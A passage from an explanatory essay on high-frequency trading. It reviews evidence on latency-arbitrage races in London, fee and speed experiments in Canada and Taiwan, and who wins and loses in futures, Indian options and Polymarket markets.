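A later version, *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (2013), which the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2015, also favors a different remedy, a single market with a tax on investment in speed, set to reflect the harm to others. It finds that this is better than offering two markets, one of which excludes fast traders, and that a complete ban is worse than either. The tax keeps some of the benefit of finding more trades. The case for the tax over batching therefore depends on how much of that benefit comes from being fast, and a lead of a few microseconds over another computer seems unlikely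 to add much.

### What failed messages reveal

A theory of races is hard to test with ordinary exchange data, which record the orders posted, cancelled and executed. If five firms try to snipe a quote and one succeeds, the record shows one trade, which looks the same as a trade with a single well-informed buyer.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used exchange messages that identify who lost a race. A sniper usually sends an "immediate-or-cancel" order, which expires if it cannot trade at once. If the sniper is too late, the exchange reports that the order has expired. A provider that tries to cancel a quote after someone has taken it gets an error message. Neither message changes the list of standing offers, so records of that list leave them out.

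The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the complete message traffic for the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. The data cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. A single clock at the outer edge of the exchange's network timestamped each message, so researchers could tell, to within a microsecond, which firm's message arrived first.

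They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade against the standing offer, while the others could be trying to trade or to cancel. At least one message had to succeed and at least one fail. The messages also had to arrive at "the same time", which is the hardest condition to define because a precise enough clock can separate any two messages.

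The researchers therefore checked whether the second firm could have been responding to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and send out the result, and the fastest trader needed another 29 to react. If the second message arrived within that time, the second firm could not have known what the first had done, so both were probably reacting to the same earlier event. The researchers calculated this limit separately for each race and capped it at 500 microseconds, and the average was about 200.

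By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence cannot explain so many races. If relevant messages had arrived at random at their average rate, two would have arrived on the same side of the market within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged 70 races a day, and some had almost none.

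The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 percent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's system let the winner's overtake it. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the day for the average FTSE 100 share but accounted for 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares.

### Six firms and half a tick

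Six firms won 82 percent of the races and accounted for more than 80 percent of the losses. That fits the model, in which equally fast firms take turns winning and slower ones rarely win. But in the model's simplest version fast firms post all the quotes, whereas in London the top six posted only 42 percent of the offers that traders took in races. Everyone else posted the other 58 percent and took 20 percent of the offers.

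Two of the top six firms posted more in races than they took, while the other four took about five times as much as they posted. Traders trying to take an offer won about 90 percent of the races, and those trying to cancel won the rest. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in 8 percent of the races that involved their quotes, compared with 35 percent for the top six. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that by the time a slower firm realizes its quote is stale, it has already received notice of the trade.

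The researchers measured the winner's profit by comparing the race price with the midpoint ten seconds later. The average profit was less than £2 a race, or a little over half a tick, where a tick is the smallest amount a price can move. About a fifth of races had lost the winner money one second later.

Over the whole sample, race profits came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points of all trading volume. Investors do not pay the half-spread in races, so the researchers also divided the profits by the volume traded outside races and got 0.53 basis points. At that rate, races cost about 50 pence on a £10,000 trade and £53,400 on £1 billion of trades. The researchers conclude that households saving for retirement need not worry about this cost, but that it matters to large investors.

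These figures depend heavily on how close together two messages have to be to count as a race:

| Longest gap allowed | Share of volume in races | Race profits, basis points of all volume | Estimated fall in trading costs without races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 100 microseconds | 13% | 0.26 | 9% |
| Main method (about 200 on average) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
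| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A longer gap includes races between firms with less advanced equipment, but also firms that were reacting to each other or to different news. A shorter gap leaves out real races. Any choice of gap misses cases where a firm sees it is too late and sends no message. The 17 percent figure is therefore best read as the middle of a wide range.

### From racing firms to paying investors

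Some of the fast firms' winnings come from one another. By our sum of the researchers' breakdown, about 32 percent of race volume was traded among the top six firms. In another 48 percent, one of the six took an offer from someone outside the group. Not all of these outsiders are investors, since some may be slower trading firms and others may be banks carrying out a pension fund's order. The messages show which firm sent them but not which customer it was acting for.

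Not every race is over a stale quote. In about 12 percent of races, someone had just improved the best price on the side where the race took place. A slower algorithm working through a large order had probably posted an unusually generous offer, which fast firms rushed to accept. The slower trader may have been happy to sell immediately at the price it had chosen. Counting the winner's entire profit as the slower trader's loss would leave out the cost that trader saved by not having to accept someone else's offer.

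The larger claim is that investors pay even if nobody snipes them, because providers widen their spreads to cover their sniping losses. The London data support the claim that providers lose money to sniping. Their average realized half-spread, which is what they keep after the price has moved, was minus 1.83 basis points in races and plus 0.23 elsewhere. Fast and slow providers lost similar amounts when someone took their quotes in a race.

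But the data do not show how much of the loss providers recover. Across all trades, the average realized half-spread was minus 0.21 basis points, so by this measure the half-spreads did not fully cover price movements against the providers, though the figure was slightly positive when measured over a second or less. Some of the cost may therefore stay with those who post the offers. If a fund's broker posted them, the fund loses directly, even if spreads do not widen.

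The 17 percent estimate assumes full recovery and comes from a version of the model that adds private news. In the earlier example, suppose that once a minute an insider also learns of an 11-cent change before anyone else. The provider now faces two losses a minute, so 10h = 2 × (11 − h) and the half-spread is 1.83 cents. A batch auction removes only the loss to public news, which brings the half-spread back to 1 cent, a fall of 45 percent.

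Aquilina and colleagues show that the same percentage can be calculated without knowing how often news arrives:

fall in the half-spread = race profits / half-spreads paid outside races

In the example, race profits are 9.17 cents a minute. Ten investors and one insider pay 1.83 cents each, or 20.17 cents in total, so race profits are again 45 percent of what they pay. In London, race profits were 0.53 basis points of the volume traded outside races, which is 17 percent of the half-spread of a little over 3 basis points that traders paid on that volume.

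The paper also reports that price impact in races equals 33 percent of the effective half-spread paid across all trades. This is larger than the 17 percent figure because price impact counts the whole movement from the old midpoint, while the sniper's profit excludes the half-spread it paid. The 17 percent figure is the better estimate of what investors could save.

It is still a prediction about a market that did not exist. It assumes that providers compete away the whole saving, that investors and insiders would trade as before, and that prices can move by any amount. A spread that is already one tick wide cannot narrow, so the benefit would have to appear as more shares on offer at the same price. That would help a fund with a large order but not someone selling ten shares.

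Whether the race profits are a transfer or a waste is also uncertain. In the model, competing firms spend the whole prize on equipment. But six firms win most races, so their owners may keep some of it as profit, and exchange messages do not show what the firms spent.

### From London shares to $5 billion a year

The researchers estimated UK race profits at about £60 million a year by multiplying profits per pound traded by the value of all UK share trading. They applied the same method to the world's stock exchanges. A rate of 0.42 basis points gives $4.8 billion for 2018, which they round to $5 billion, and the lowest and highest rates in the table above give $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic brought heavy trading and large price movements, a calculation that also accounts for volatility gives $7.0 billion.

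The London results fit together so well that applying them to other countries' exchanges looks safer than it is. Daily trading volume explained 81 percent of the variation in daily race profits, but this relationship was measured across busy and quiet days on one exchange over nine weeks. It provides little evidence about whether another country's exchange has the same profits per pound traded.

The three large US exchange groups account for about $2.8 billion of the $4.8 billion. US markets differ from London's because the same share trades on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others. That suggests the London rate is too low for the United States. But the calculation also applies the London rate unchanged to Shenzhen and Shanghai, which account for another $600 million, with no direct evidence of races there.

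The trading figures also include opening and closing auctions on some exchanges, where this kind of race does not occur, and omit off-exchange electronic trading, where it can. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge all this and offer the total only as an order of magnitude. The total also covers only shares. Budish and colleagues had earlier estimated that a single kind of race, over price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index, was worth about $75 million a year.

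Better estimates for other markets would require the same kind of data on failed messages. When the London study appeared, most regulators did not collect these messages, and exchanges kept them inconsistently.

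## What happened to investors' costs when fast trading changed

The London messages can't show what investors would have paid with fewer races. Some evidence comes from natural experiments created by new exchange rules, a regulator's fee and rain. The results conflict, partly because some of these events hampered traders who post offers and others hampered those who accept them.

### Automatic quotes in New York

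Until 2003, people on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange updated its best bids and asks by hand. The exchange then automated the updates, so a program could see a new price as soon as the order book changed. Because the exchange did this for some stocks before others, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) could compare the two groups in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* They found that the change increased algorithmic trading, which narrowed spreads, chiefly for large companies' shares. Aldridge adds that quotes became more informative. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013) point out in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* that human market makers took part in less of the trading afterwards.

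This is good evidence that programs can do a dealer's work for less. But in 2003 the alternative to a program was often a person. Ten years later, programs posted most of the quotes, and the events researchers could study mostly changed the costs or speed of some programs relative to others.

### A fee on messages in Canada

On April 1, 2012, the regulator that monitors Canada's stock exchanges changed how it recovered its costs. Instead of charging for trading volume alone, it began charging for each trade and for each message that posted, revised or cancelled an offer. Someone who sends a few orders a month would hardly notice the change, but a program that posts offers may send a great many messages for each trade, because it has to revise its offers whenever relevant news arrives.

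The fees look small. Malinova and colleagues estimate that a trade cost 2.2 cents in fees before the change. In April it cost about 5.5 cents, plus 0.022 cents per message. A market maker that sent 100 messages for each trade would pay 7.7 cents, and one that sent 1,000 would pay 27.5 cents. By comparison, the exchange paid a rebate of 62 to 64 cents when a typical limit order for 200 shares traded. Traders did not know the new fees in advance, because each trader's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent. Some may have cut their messages by more than the fee justified.

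Trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30 percent. Malinova, Park and Riordan attribute the drop mainly to high-frequency market makers, the fast firms that post offers, in the later version of *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?* Bid-ask spreads rose by 13 percent across the market. Individual investors paid effective spreads that were 9 percent larger, and 30 percent fewer of their aggressive orders traded. The effective spread leaves out orders that never execute, so the 9 percent does not capture all of the harm. For institutions that used marketable orders, which are priced to trade at once, implementation shortfall rose by almost 29 percent.

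Individuals' costs rose little in dollar terms. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, cite a 0.9 basis point increase in individuals' effective spread, or at most 90 cents on a $10,000 order. Shortfall rose by 4.9 basis points, or $4,900 on $10 million, for institutions that used only marketable orders. It rose by 1.2 basis points for institutions that also posted limit orders, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

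Canada requires brokers to send individuals' orders to the public markets, so the spreads there affect these investors directly. In the United States, wholesalers fill most such orders, so the same fee might have affected individuals differently.

The 2013 draft reached a different conclusion about who bore the costs. It found that spreads rose 9 percent and that individuals paid no more on market orders but lost on their limit orders. Prices moved further against these limit orders after they traded, and the spread they earned did not rise enough to make up for it. Individuals traded less than 54 percent of their volume with market orders, so this affected almost half of their trading. Institutions' returns on market orders nearly doubled despite wider spreads, probably because market makers revised their quotes less often, so more of the quotes that institutions accepted were stale.

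Both versions support the conclusion that spreads widened when fast market makers cut back. The 9 percent increase for individuals is less certain, since it appeared only after the researchers revised their analysis. The fee also applied to all Canadian shares from the same day, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so something else that happened that spring might explain part of the change. But a study by Lepone and Sacco of a smaller Canadian exchange, Chi-X, found a similar rise in spreads over 19 months, which makes it less likely that a brief, unrelated event was responsible.

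### Why some large orders became cheaper

A fund buying millions of dollars' worth of shares cares less about the first half-spread than about how far the price rises while it buys. Korajczyk and Murphy examined about 1.2 million large institutional trades in Canada between January 2012 and June 2013. The regulator gave them about 60 billion messages that identified each trader by a consistent pseudonym, so they could follow a fund's order and see how the fast market makers responded to it.

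The researchers divided each order's shortfall into a fixed cost and a price impact, the part that grows with order size. After the fee, the average fixed cost rose by about 3 basis points, while price impact fell by about 15 percent. As a result, orders above roughly $2 million became cheaper to trade, while smaller ones became more expensive.

An order breaks even when 15 percent of its price impact equals 3 basis points, or at an impact of 20 basis points. Suppose a $2 million order has this impact and impact grows in proportion to order size. A $1 million order then saves only 1.5 basis points, so it is $150 worse off after the higher fixed cost. A $4 million order saves 6 basis points and is $1,200 better off.

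A market maker that has sold shares to a fund wants to buy them back, and it competes with the fund if it does so while the fund is still buying. Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast market makers reversed 32.4 percent of a moderate position within 15 minutes when an institution was trading, compared with 21.6 percent otherwise. They attribute the difference to what market makers infer from the institution's order. Past returns and imbalances between buy and sell orders, which anyone can observe, helped predict when such an order was under way. The fee made it more expensive to keep adjusting quotes in response to these signals.

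The saving went mainly to institutions whose earlier trades had been unusually profitable. Their price impact fell by 28 percent, while the reductions for other institutions were smaller and statistically weaker. A pension fund that sells shares only to pay its members may therefore have faced the higher fixed cost with little to offset it.

This makes it hard to call the fall in large investors' costs a clear benefit to slow participants. Part of the skilled funds' gain may have come from people placing small orders, who paid wider spreads. But a fund has more reason to do research if it can trade on it without revealing it too soon. Korajczyk and Murphy worry that fast trading could discourage this research and make prices less accurate.

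### Rain on the microwave links

The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and the New York area by microwave, because radio signals travel faster through air than light does through glass fibre. Heavy rain interrupts the signals, and firms that rely on them temporarily lose their lead. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, used these interruptions to study how that lead affects other traders' costs. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) reports that effective spreads fell by 2.6 percent when rain disrupted the links.

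Rain is a convincing natural experiment because traders don't cause it and it comes and goes many times. But like the Nasdaq feed upgrade, it changes trading speed by only a few milliseconds, since other programs keep trading over cables.

Giving traders more speed has also lowered costs. Indriawan and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Brogaard and others, in which effective spreads fell by 2.0 percent after market makers gained a better co-location service that helped them manage the shares they held. They also cite a 10 percent fall after an upgrade reduced latency in Japan. These results can be consistent with the American one, since the speed lost there had helped traders pick off quotes, while the speed added in Sweden helped firms post them.

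### The dispute over TSX Alpha

If speed helps when providers have it, an exchange might give them a head start. In September 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an asymmetric speed bump, which delayed orders by one to three milliseconds but exempted certain orders that only post offers.

When a large investor bought on several exchanges at once, the head start also let a provider see the trades elsewhere and cancel its offer on Alpha before the delayed part of the order arrived. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017) concluded in *The Value of a Millisecond* that fast providers used the delay to avoid such orders and that liquidity in the wider market suffered. Anderson and colleagues (2018) found no evidence in the Bank of Canada paper *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* that the redesign changed trading costs across the market.

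Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, and began paying traders who accepted offers. Such payments attract different customers whatever the exchange's speed, so the effects of the delay and the fees are hard to separate. It remains unclear from this case whether protecting providers lowers investors' total costs when the same shares trade on other exchanges without a delay.

### Taiwan gives up batch auctions

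The nearest thing to a direct test of batch auctions comes from the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which was the only large exchange to use them as its main way of trading. It held one every five seconds until March 23, 2020, when it began to match each order as it arrived. If the theory of latency arbitrage is right, liquidity providers should then have started to lose more on stale quotes.

Indriawan and colleagues studied the shares of Taiwan's 100 largest listed companies. They matched each with a South Korean share of similar market value, trading volume and volatility, then compared the period from November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020. They estimated the effect of the switch as the change in Taiwan minus the change in Korea.

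An auction has no standing bid and ask in the usual sense, so the researchers had to construct a spread. They treat the best orders left unfilled after each auction as the bid and ask. Suppose buyers want 20 shares at NT$10.00 and more at NT$9.99, while sellers offer 50 shares at NT$10.00. The auction executes 20 shares at NT$10.00 and leaves 30 unsold, so the bid is NT$9.99 and the ask is NT$10.00. The midpoint is NT$9.995, and an impatient buyer has paid half a cent above it. This is a sensible way to compare the two systems, although it doesn't account for the wait until the next auction.

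They measured price impact over the 15 seconds after each trade. All the figures below are full spreads, in basis points, and the effective spread is the sum of the other two:

| Measure | Before | After | Estimated effect of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

Adverse selection rose, as the theory predicts. The realized spread, which covers a provider's other costs and its profit, fell, offsetting part of the increase. It may have fallen because providers can trade at any moment in a continuous market and so get rid of unwanted shares sooner. Higher volume may also have spread the cost of their equipment over more trades, and new competitors may have reduced their profits. The data do not separate these explanations.

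The rise in takers' costs is less certain than the rise in adverse selection. Applying the estimated percentage changes to the averages before the switch gives a rise of 1.7 basis points in price impact and a fall of 1.9 in the realized spread. Together, these changes would slightly reduce takers' costs, but the estimate for the effective spread itself is an increase of 1.1 basis points. The conversions are only approximate because the researchers estimated each effect separately in standard deviations and then converted it to a percentage.

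Even if the 5.1 percent figure is right, the extra cost is small. A taker pays half the effective spread, so it comes to about NT$6 on a trade of NT$100,000, compared with NT$300 in tax on selling the same shares.

Liquidity providers pay a lower sales tax of 15 basis points. When the market switched to continuous trading, their average realized spread after tax fell from 2.73 basis points to 0.07, which suggests that they were barely covering their other costs. But if a provider can resell within five seconds, the spread after the switch is 2.91 basis points. How much a provider benefits from the new system therefore depends a good deal on speed.

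Trading volume rose by 5.8 percent relative to Korea, and the average trade became smaller. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage generated most of the extra volume, but their data do not identify the traders. The abstract of a later version, *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (University of Technology Sydney, 2022), reports that arbitrage volume rose by more than other volume fell. An exchange earns fees on both kinds of volume, so it can profit from a change that drives some investors away.

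### A new system in the middle of a crash

The exchange had planned the switch to continuous trading for years and made it during the first weeks of the pandemic. Taiwan's market lost US$340 billion in value in two weeks during a sell-off that month, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Sudden, frequent news makes quotes go stale more often under any trading system, so anyone who simply compared the months before and after the switch would attribute some of the pandemic's effects to continuous trading.

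Comparing Taiwan with South Korea removes much of this problem, because South Korea had a similar early outbreak and a similar public health response. Price impact in Taiwan rose by 81 percent in the raw averages, but by 36 percent after the researchers compared it with Korea and adjusted for trading conditions. Their main analysis left out February, March and April, and adverse selection still rose when they put those months back.

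All of Taiwan's shares switched on the same day, so anything else that affected Taiwan but not South Korea could be mistaken for an effect of the new system. South Korea banned short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, in mid-March 2020 and kept the ban throughout the later period, which may have changed trading costs there. Taiwan had its own boom in 2020, when average daily trading exceeded NT$200 billion for the first time, according to The Taiwan Monthly.

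The statistical adjustments could also hide part of the effect. The researchers held trading volume, volatility and trade size constant, although the switch appears to have changed all three. If continuous trading made prices more volatile, and volatility then widened spreads, the estimate would leave out that widening.

### Gains for smaller companies, losses for individuals

The change in trading costs for Taiwan's largest companies differed between busy and quiet shares. Indriawan and colleagues divided the 100 shares into three groups by trading volume. Price impact rose by 39 percent in the busiest group and by 33 percent in the quietest. Effective spreads widened most in the busiest group. In the quietest group, takers paid about the same as before because the fall in realized spreads offset the extra adverse selection.

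Even the less actively traded shares in this sample belong to large companies. *Frequent Batch Auctions vs. Continuous Trading* (Lee, Riccò and Wang, 2026) also covers smaller ones. According to Aldridge's summary, the switch significantly improved liquidity and price efficiency for small and medium-sized companies, whose shares also earned unusually high returns, but it improved price efficiency only marginally for large companies.

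But they also found that faster traders captured more of the gains and that individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more. Before the launch, the exchange had expected the greatest effect on day traders and institutions, Kao reported in *New system a bigger change for day traders, but better*. Day traders try to profit from small price changes, but a person who trades once a day can also leave an offer posted while others react to news.

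Liquidity can improve while individuals lose more, as in the invented ledger, where takers gained and slow providers lost more. Individuals in Taiwan might pay less to trade immediately but lose more on their limit orders, or they might choose worse times to trade. Without the amounts for each type of order, we cannot tell which explanation accounts for the losses.

### A market maker's verdict on Taiwan

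Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) gives a much more favourable account. Citadel Securities is a large market maker that profits from trading quickly, so it has a commercial interest in keeping markets continuous. Its study compares the year before the switch with the year after, using Hong Kong as the comparison market.

Citadel Securities' best evidence concerns depth, the number of shares on offer near the current price. The five best price levels held about 600,000 shares on average before the switch and 1.3 million afterwards. For the 30 most traded shares, depth rose to four or five times its earlier level, while there was no comparable change in Hong Kong. Indriawan and colleagues found slightly less depth at the best price, which is compatible with this evidence because Citadel Securities found the increase further from the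 midpoint. A fund that has to buy at several price levels might gain a lot from the added depth, but someone buying a few hundred shares would gain little.

The claim that investors saved between NT$550 million and NT$1.36 billion a year is much weaker. For the lower figure, Citadel Securities used short-term volatility in place of the spread. Two-minute volatility fell from 0.0147 percent to 0.0139 percent, and multiplying the difference by the value of a year's trading gives NT$550 million. But this volatility was only about 1.5 basis points, whereas Indriawan and colleagues measured an average quoted spread of 23 basis points before the switch. Volatility can fall without any change in the spread, so the calculation is weak evidence of what takers paid. The higher figure uses an estimated narrowing of 0.2 basis points for an average-sized order, which saves only NT$2 on a trade of NT$100,000.

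The choice of comparison market also matters. Citadel Securities reports that volatility fell by about 18 percent relative to Hong Kong, while Indriawan and colleagues found that it rose by 5.4 percent relative to Korea. These results may not conflict outright, because the first measured price changes over two minutes and the second measured the gap between each day's highest and lowest price. But neither should be cited alone as the effect on volatility.

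Trading volume rose by 95 percent in Taiwan and by 80 percent in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities describes this difference of 15 percentage points as an additional increase of 15 percent. Taiwan's volume rose by about 8 percent relative to Hong Kong's, which is closer to the 5.8 percent estimated from the Korean comparison. Taiwan had accepted only limit orders before the switch, and the new order types it introduced at the same time may also have increased trading and depth.

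### What five-second auctions can tell us

Taiwan's old auctions lasted five seconds, while Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested auctions of a tenth of a second. The shorter auctions would make people wait far less and let providers trade more often, so the costs of Taiwan's system are limited evidence about the faster version.

Taiwan's earlier reforms suggest that the interval between auctions matters. In *Call auction frequency and market quality*, Twu and Wang (2018) found that overall market quality improved as the exchange shortened the interval in four steps from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. If costs then rose when the exchange moved from five-second auctions to continuous trading, the best interval for Taiwan's busiest shares may be less than five seconds but still above zero, though nobody has tried one in that range there.

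European exchanges run auctions lasting less than a second alongside continuous trading. *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions* (2023) reports that more trading in these auctions reduced adverse selection, as the theory predicts, but was also associated with lower liquidity and less accurate prices. Most of these auctions take their prices from continuous markets. Aldridge cites a European Securities and Markets Authority review in which 99.9 percent of the orders followed a reference price set elsewhere. A market that batched all its trading might therefore behave differently.

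### Which orders and which shares

The result for slow participants depends as much on the kind of order they use as on the change in speed. In Canada, hampering fast market makers made immediate trading more expensive, at least in the later analysis. It did not help people who posted limit orders, whose adverse selection also rose in the earlier draft. In Taiwan, continuous trading increased adverse selection on standing offers generally. People who post an offer and don't monitor it can lose either when fast providers withdraw or when a new system makes sniping easier.

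The evidence on order size comes mostly from Canada, where fast market makers appear to make small orders cheaper and skilled institutions' large orders more expensive. The $2 million boundary is specific to that market and fee, and it would shift if spreads or price impact were different. In Taiwan, the additional depth away from the best price might help large orders, but the studies there did not track complete institutional orders, so they cannot show whether other traders raised prices before a fund had finished buying.

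Automation in New York helped large companies' shares most, whereas continuous trading in Taiwan raised costs in the busiest large shares and improved liquidity in smaller ones. These results seem to conflict, but the two markets were different before the changes. In New York, people still updated the quotes, and automation gave programs better access to the market. Taiwan's traders already used an electronic system, and a busy share would attract plenty of buyers and sellers to each five-second auction. Continuous trading could add little convenience for those shares, but it gave snipers many more opportunities.

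In a quiet share, investors gain more from being able to trade whenever a counterparty appears, and fewer races between fast traders add to their costs. This fits a model by Menkveld and Zoican that Indriawan and colleagues use to interpret their results. In the model, a faster exchange helps providers update their quotes but also exposes them to more snipers. Which effect is larger depends on how often news arrives compared with ordinary investors. The model can explain why spreads respond differently across shares, but not why individuals trading shares in Taiwan's smaller companies lost more while the liquidity of those shares improved.

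## Account records of who loses and to whom

Spreads and price impact measure what each trade costs. Account records link all of a trader's purchases and sales, so researchers can add up the trader's gains and losses, check whether the same people keep losing, and see who was on the other side. The money traders lose often goes to people who know more, or to brokers and the tax office, rather than to the fastest traders.

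### Heavy losses in a slow market

Taiwan provides a baseline from before high-frequency trading. *Just How Much Do Individual Investors Lose by Trading?* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2009) uses the complete trading history of every investor in Taiwan. Trading cost individuals as a group 3.8 percentage points of return a year, or 2.2 percent of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions gained 1.5 points a year.

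Other traders received only part of what individuals lost. CXO Advisory's *Individuals => Institutions* summarizes a 2005 version of the study, which covers 1995 to 1999. Transaction taxes made up 34 percent of the loss, commissions 32 percent, losses on the trades themselves 27 percent, and badly timed moves in and out of the market 7 percent. Brokers and the government therefore took about 2.5 percentage points a year, while individuals lost about one point on the trades themselves.

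Almost all of the individuals' losses came from aggressive orders, which are priced to trade at once. Their patient orders made small gains at first, but these later faded or reversed. Institutions earned most of their money quickly, by taking the other side of aggressive orders. Their own aggressive orders took longer to pay off, which suggests that institutions also knew more.

Races between computers cannot explain any of this, because the exchange still used batch auctions. Studies of modern markets that find individuals losing to professionals by accepting their offers are describing a pattern that also existed without fast machines.

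### Index futures and the Flash Crash

US futures regulators can see which account made each trade. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko used such records in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders* (2012) to study the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. High-frequency firms that mostly accepted offers made an average of $1.92 per contract when trading with large institutions and $3.49 with small traders. A contract represented about $55,000 of shares in 2010, so small traders lost about 0.6 basis points, close to the cost of races in London. Small traders may have lost more than institutions because they reacted more slowly or were worse at judging when to trade.

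Averages over ordinary days leave out the rare day when the market breaks down. On May 6, 2010, a large automated program sold E-mini futures, and the price fell by about 5 percent before recovering most of the loss within half an hour. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun (2017) examined the account records and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These firms normally hold small positions for short periods, so they bought a little and soon sold it again. They did not start the crash, but they could not absorb the selling. Those who sold near the bottom bore the losses, and anyone able and willing to buy from them gained, however slowly they traded.

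### Individuals and algorithms in India

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India, reported much larger losses in 2024. Of more than 10 million individuals who traded share futures and options in the three years to March 2024, 93 percent lost money. Together they lost about 1.8 trillion rupees, including roughly 0.5 trillion in fees and taxes.

In the last of those years, firms trading for their own accounts made about 330 billion rupees before costs, and foreign investors made 280 billion. More than 95 percent of each group's profits came from algorithmic trading. But an algorithm can be a program that races to trade first, a slow statistical model, or a tool that splits a large order into pieces. The figures show that individuals lost to firms that use algorithms, but not how much the algorithms' speed mattered.

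### Polymarket's few large winners

Researchers can calculate each Polymarket account's profit from the public blockchain. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 588 million trades worth $67 billion. Of the users who made money, the top 1 percent took 76.5 percent of the profits. Co-author Charles Martineau told Bloomberg that about 69 percent of all users have lost money since 2022.

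The public dataset *Polymarket Users* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) measures an account's profit as its cash plus the market value of its open positions. It also includes profit figures limited to settled markets and to markets without fees. It flags wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves or a partner to create the appearance of activity, but the main profit figures still include those trades.

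So few people could take a 76.5 percent share without an unfair advantage, because the money at stake is just as concentrated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1 percent of Polymarket accounts supply 79.2 percent of the money staked. With stakes this unequal, a few large accounts would take most of the winnings even if every account bet on fair coin tosses. The two percentages describe different groups, so they don't show that the same accounts top both lists.

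The type of order traders use is better evidence. Successful traders mostly post standing offers, which turn out well once the events are decided, while unsuccessful traders mostly accept other traders' offers. Akey and colleagues also examined the most successful accounts closely and concluded that inside information is unlikely to explain the largest gains.

Traders who post offers can also lose money. *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026), which is based on a discussion with three of the researchers, reports that the traders who lose the most also provide liquidity. An account that posts many offers earns many small spreads but can lose heavily when better-informed traders accept its offers.

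### Bots that enter days earlier

*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Silverman, Popper and Patino, Bloomberg, April 2026) identifies bots by their trading behavior, using a rule devised by Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor. The rule labels an account a bot if it averages at least 50 trades on the days it is active, or makes at least 1,000 trades in all. Most of these accounts lost money, but together they had gained $131 million since the start of 2025, most of it in 823 accounts that made more than $100,000 each.

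Everyone else together lost $131 million, because the two groups' profits must sum to zero. Dividing the accounts by their holders' birthdays would also produce equal and opposite totals, though probably smaller ones.

Della Vedova's own study, which Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes, examines where such gains come from. It splits the result of each of 222 million trades into direction (whether the trader picked the right side) and execution (whether the price was good). Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3 percent of the time but lost money, while bots picked it 49.9 percent of the time and made $133 million.

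A winning contract earns 15 cents for someone who bought it at 85 cents and 50 cents for someone who bought it at 50. On average, bots bought more than eight days before the outcome and casual traders about three days before. Buying earlier accounted for roughly 70 percent of the bots' advantage. The rest came from better order placement and from earning the spread instead of paying it.

A five-day lead hardly depends on reaction speed, since a person could have bought at the same time as the bot. On these figures, reaction speed can account for at most the remaining 30 percent, and probably less, because a patient person can also post an offer and earn the spread.

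Della Vedova's result is good evidence that a high rate of correct picks doesn't make money, but weaker evidence that the bots had no forecasting skill. Suppose prices are fair, so that contracts at 50 cents win half the time and contracts at 85 cents win 85 percent of the time. Someone who buys early at 50 cents and someone who buys late at 85 cents both break even on average, though the late buyer is right far more often. Buying early makes money only if the early price is too low, and recognizing such prices is itself a kind of forecasting. Bots that earned $133 million must have won more often, contract for contract, than the prices they paid implied.

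### Prices that do not add up

Traders can sometimes profit without predicting the outcome. Suppose three candidates are the only possible winners, and contracts on them cost 45, 38 and 14 cents. Buying all three costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whoever wins. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent prices like these on Polymarket between April 2024 and April 2025.

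Prices can also be inconsistent across two markets. A team that wins by two goals has also won, so a contract on "wins by at least two" should never cost more than one on "wins". If "wins" costs 40 cents and a bet against "wins by at least two" costs 55, buying both costs 95 cents and pays at least a dollar. The researchers used a language model to help find markets that are logically connected in this way.

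Speed helps because rivals look for the same gaps and the two purchases happen one after another. A trader who completes only one of them is left with an ordinary bet. The $40 million came from whoever had posted the cheap offers, and some of those may have been other bots, so the figure doesn't measure what slow participants lost. The purchases also push prices back towards consistency, which helps whoever buys next.

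### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin bet

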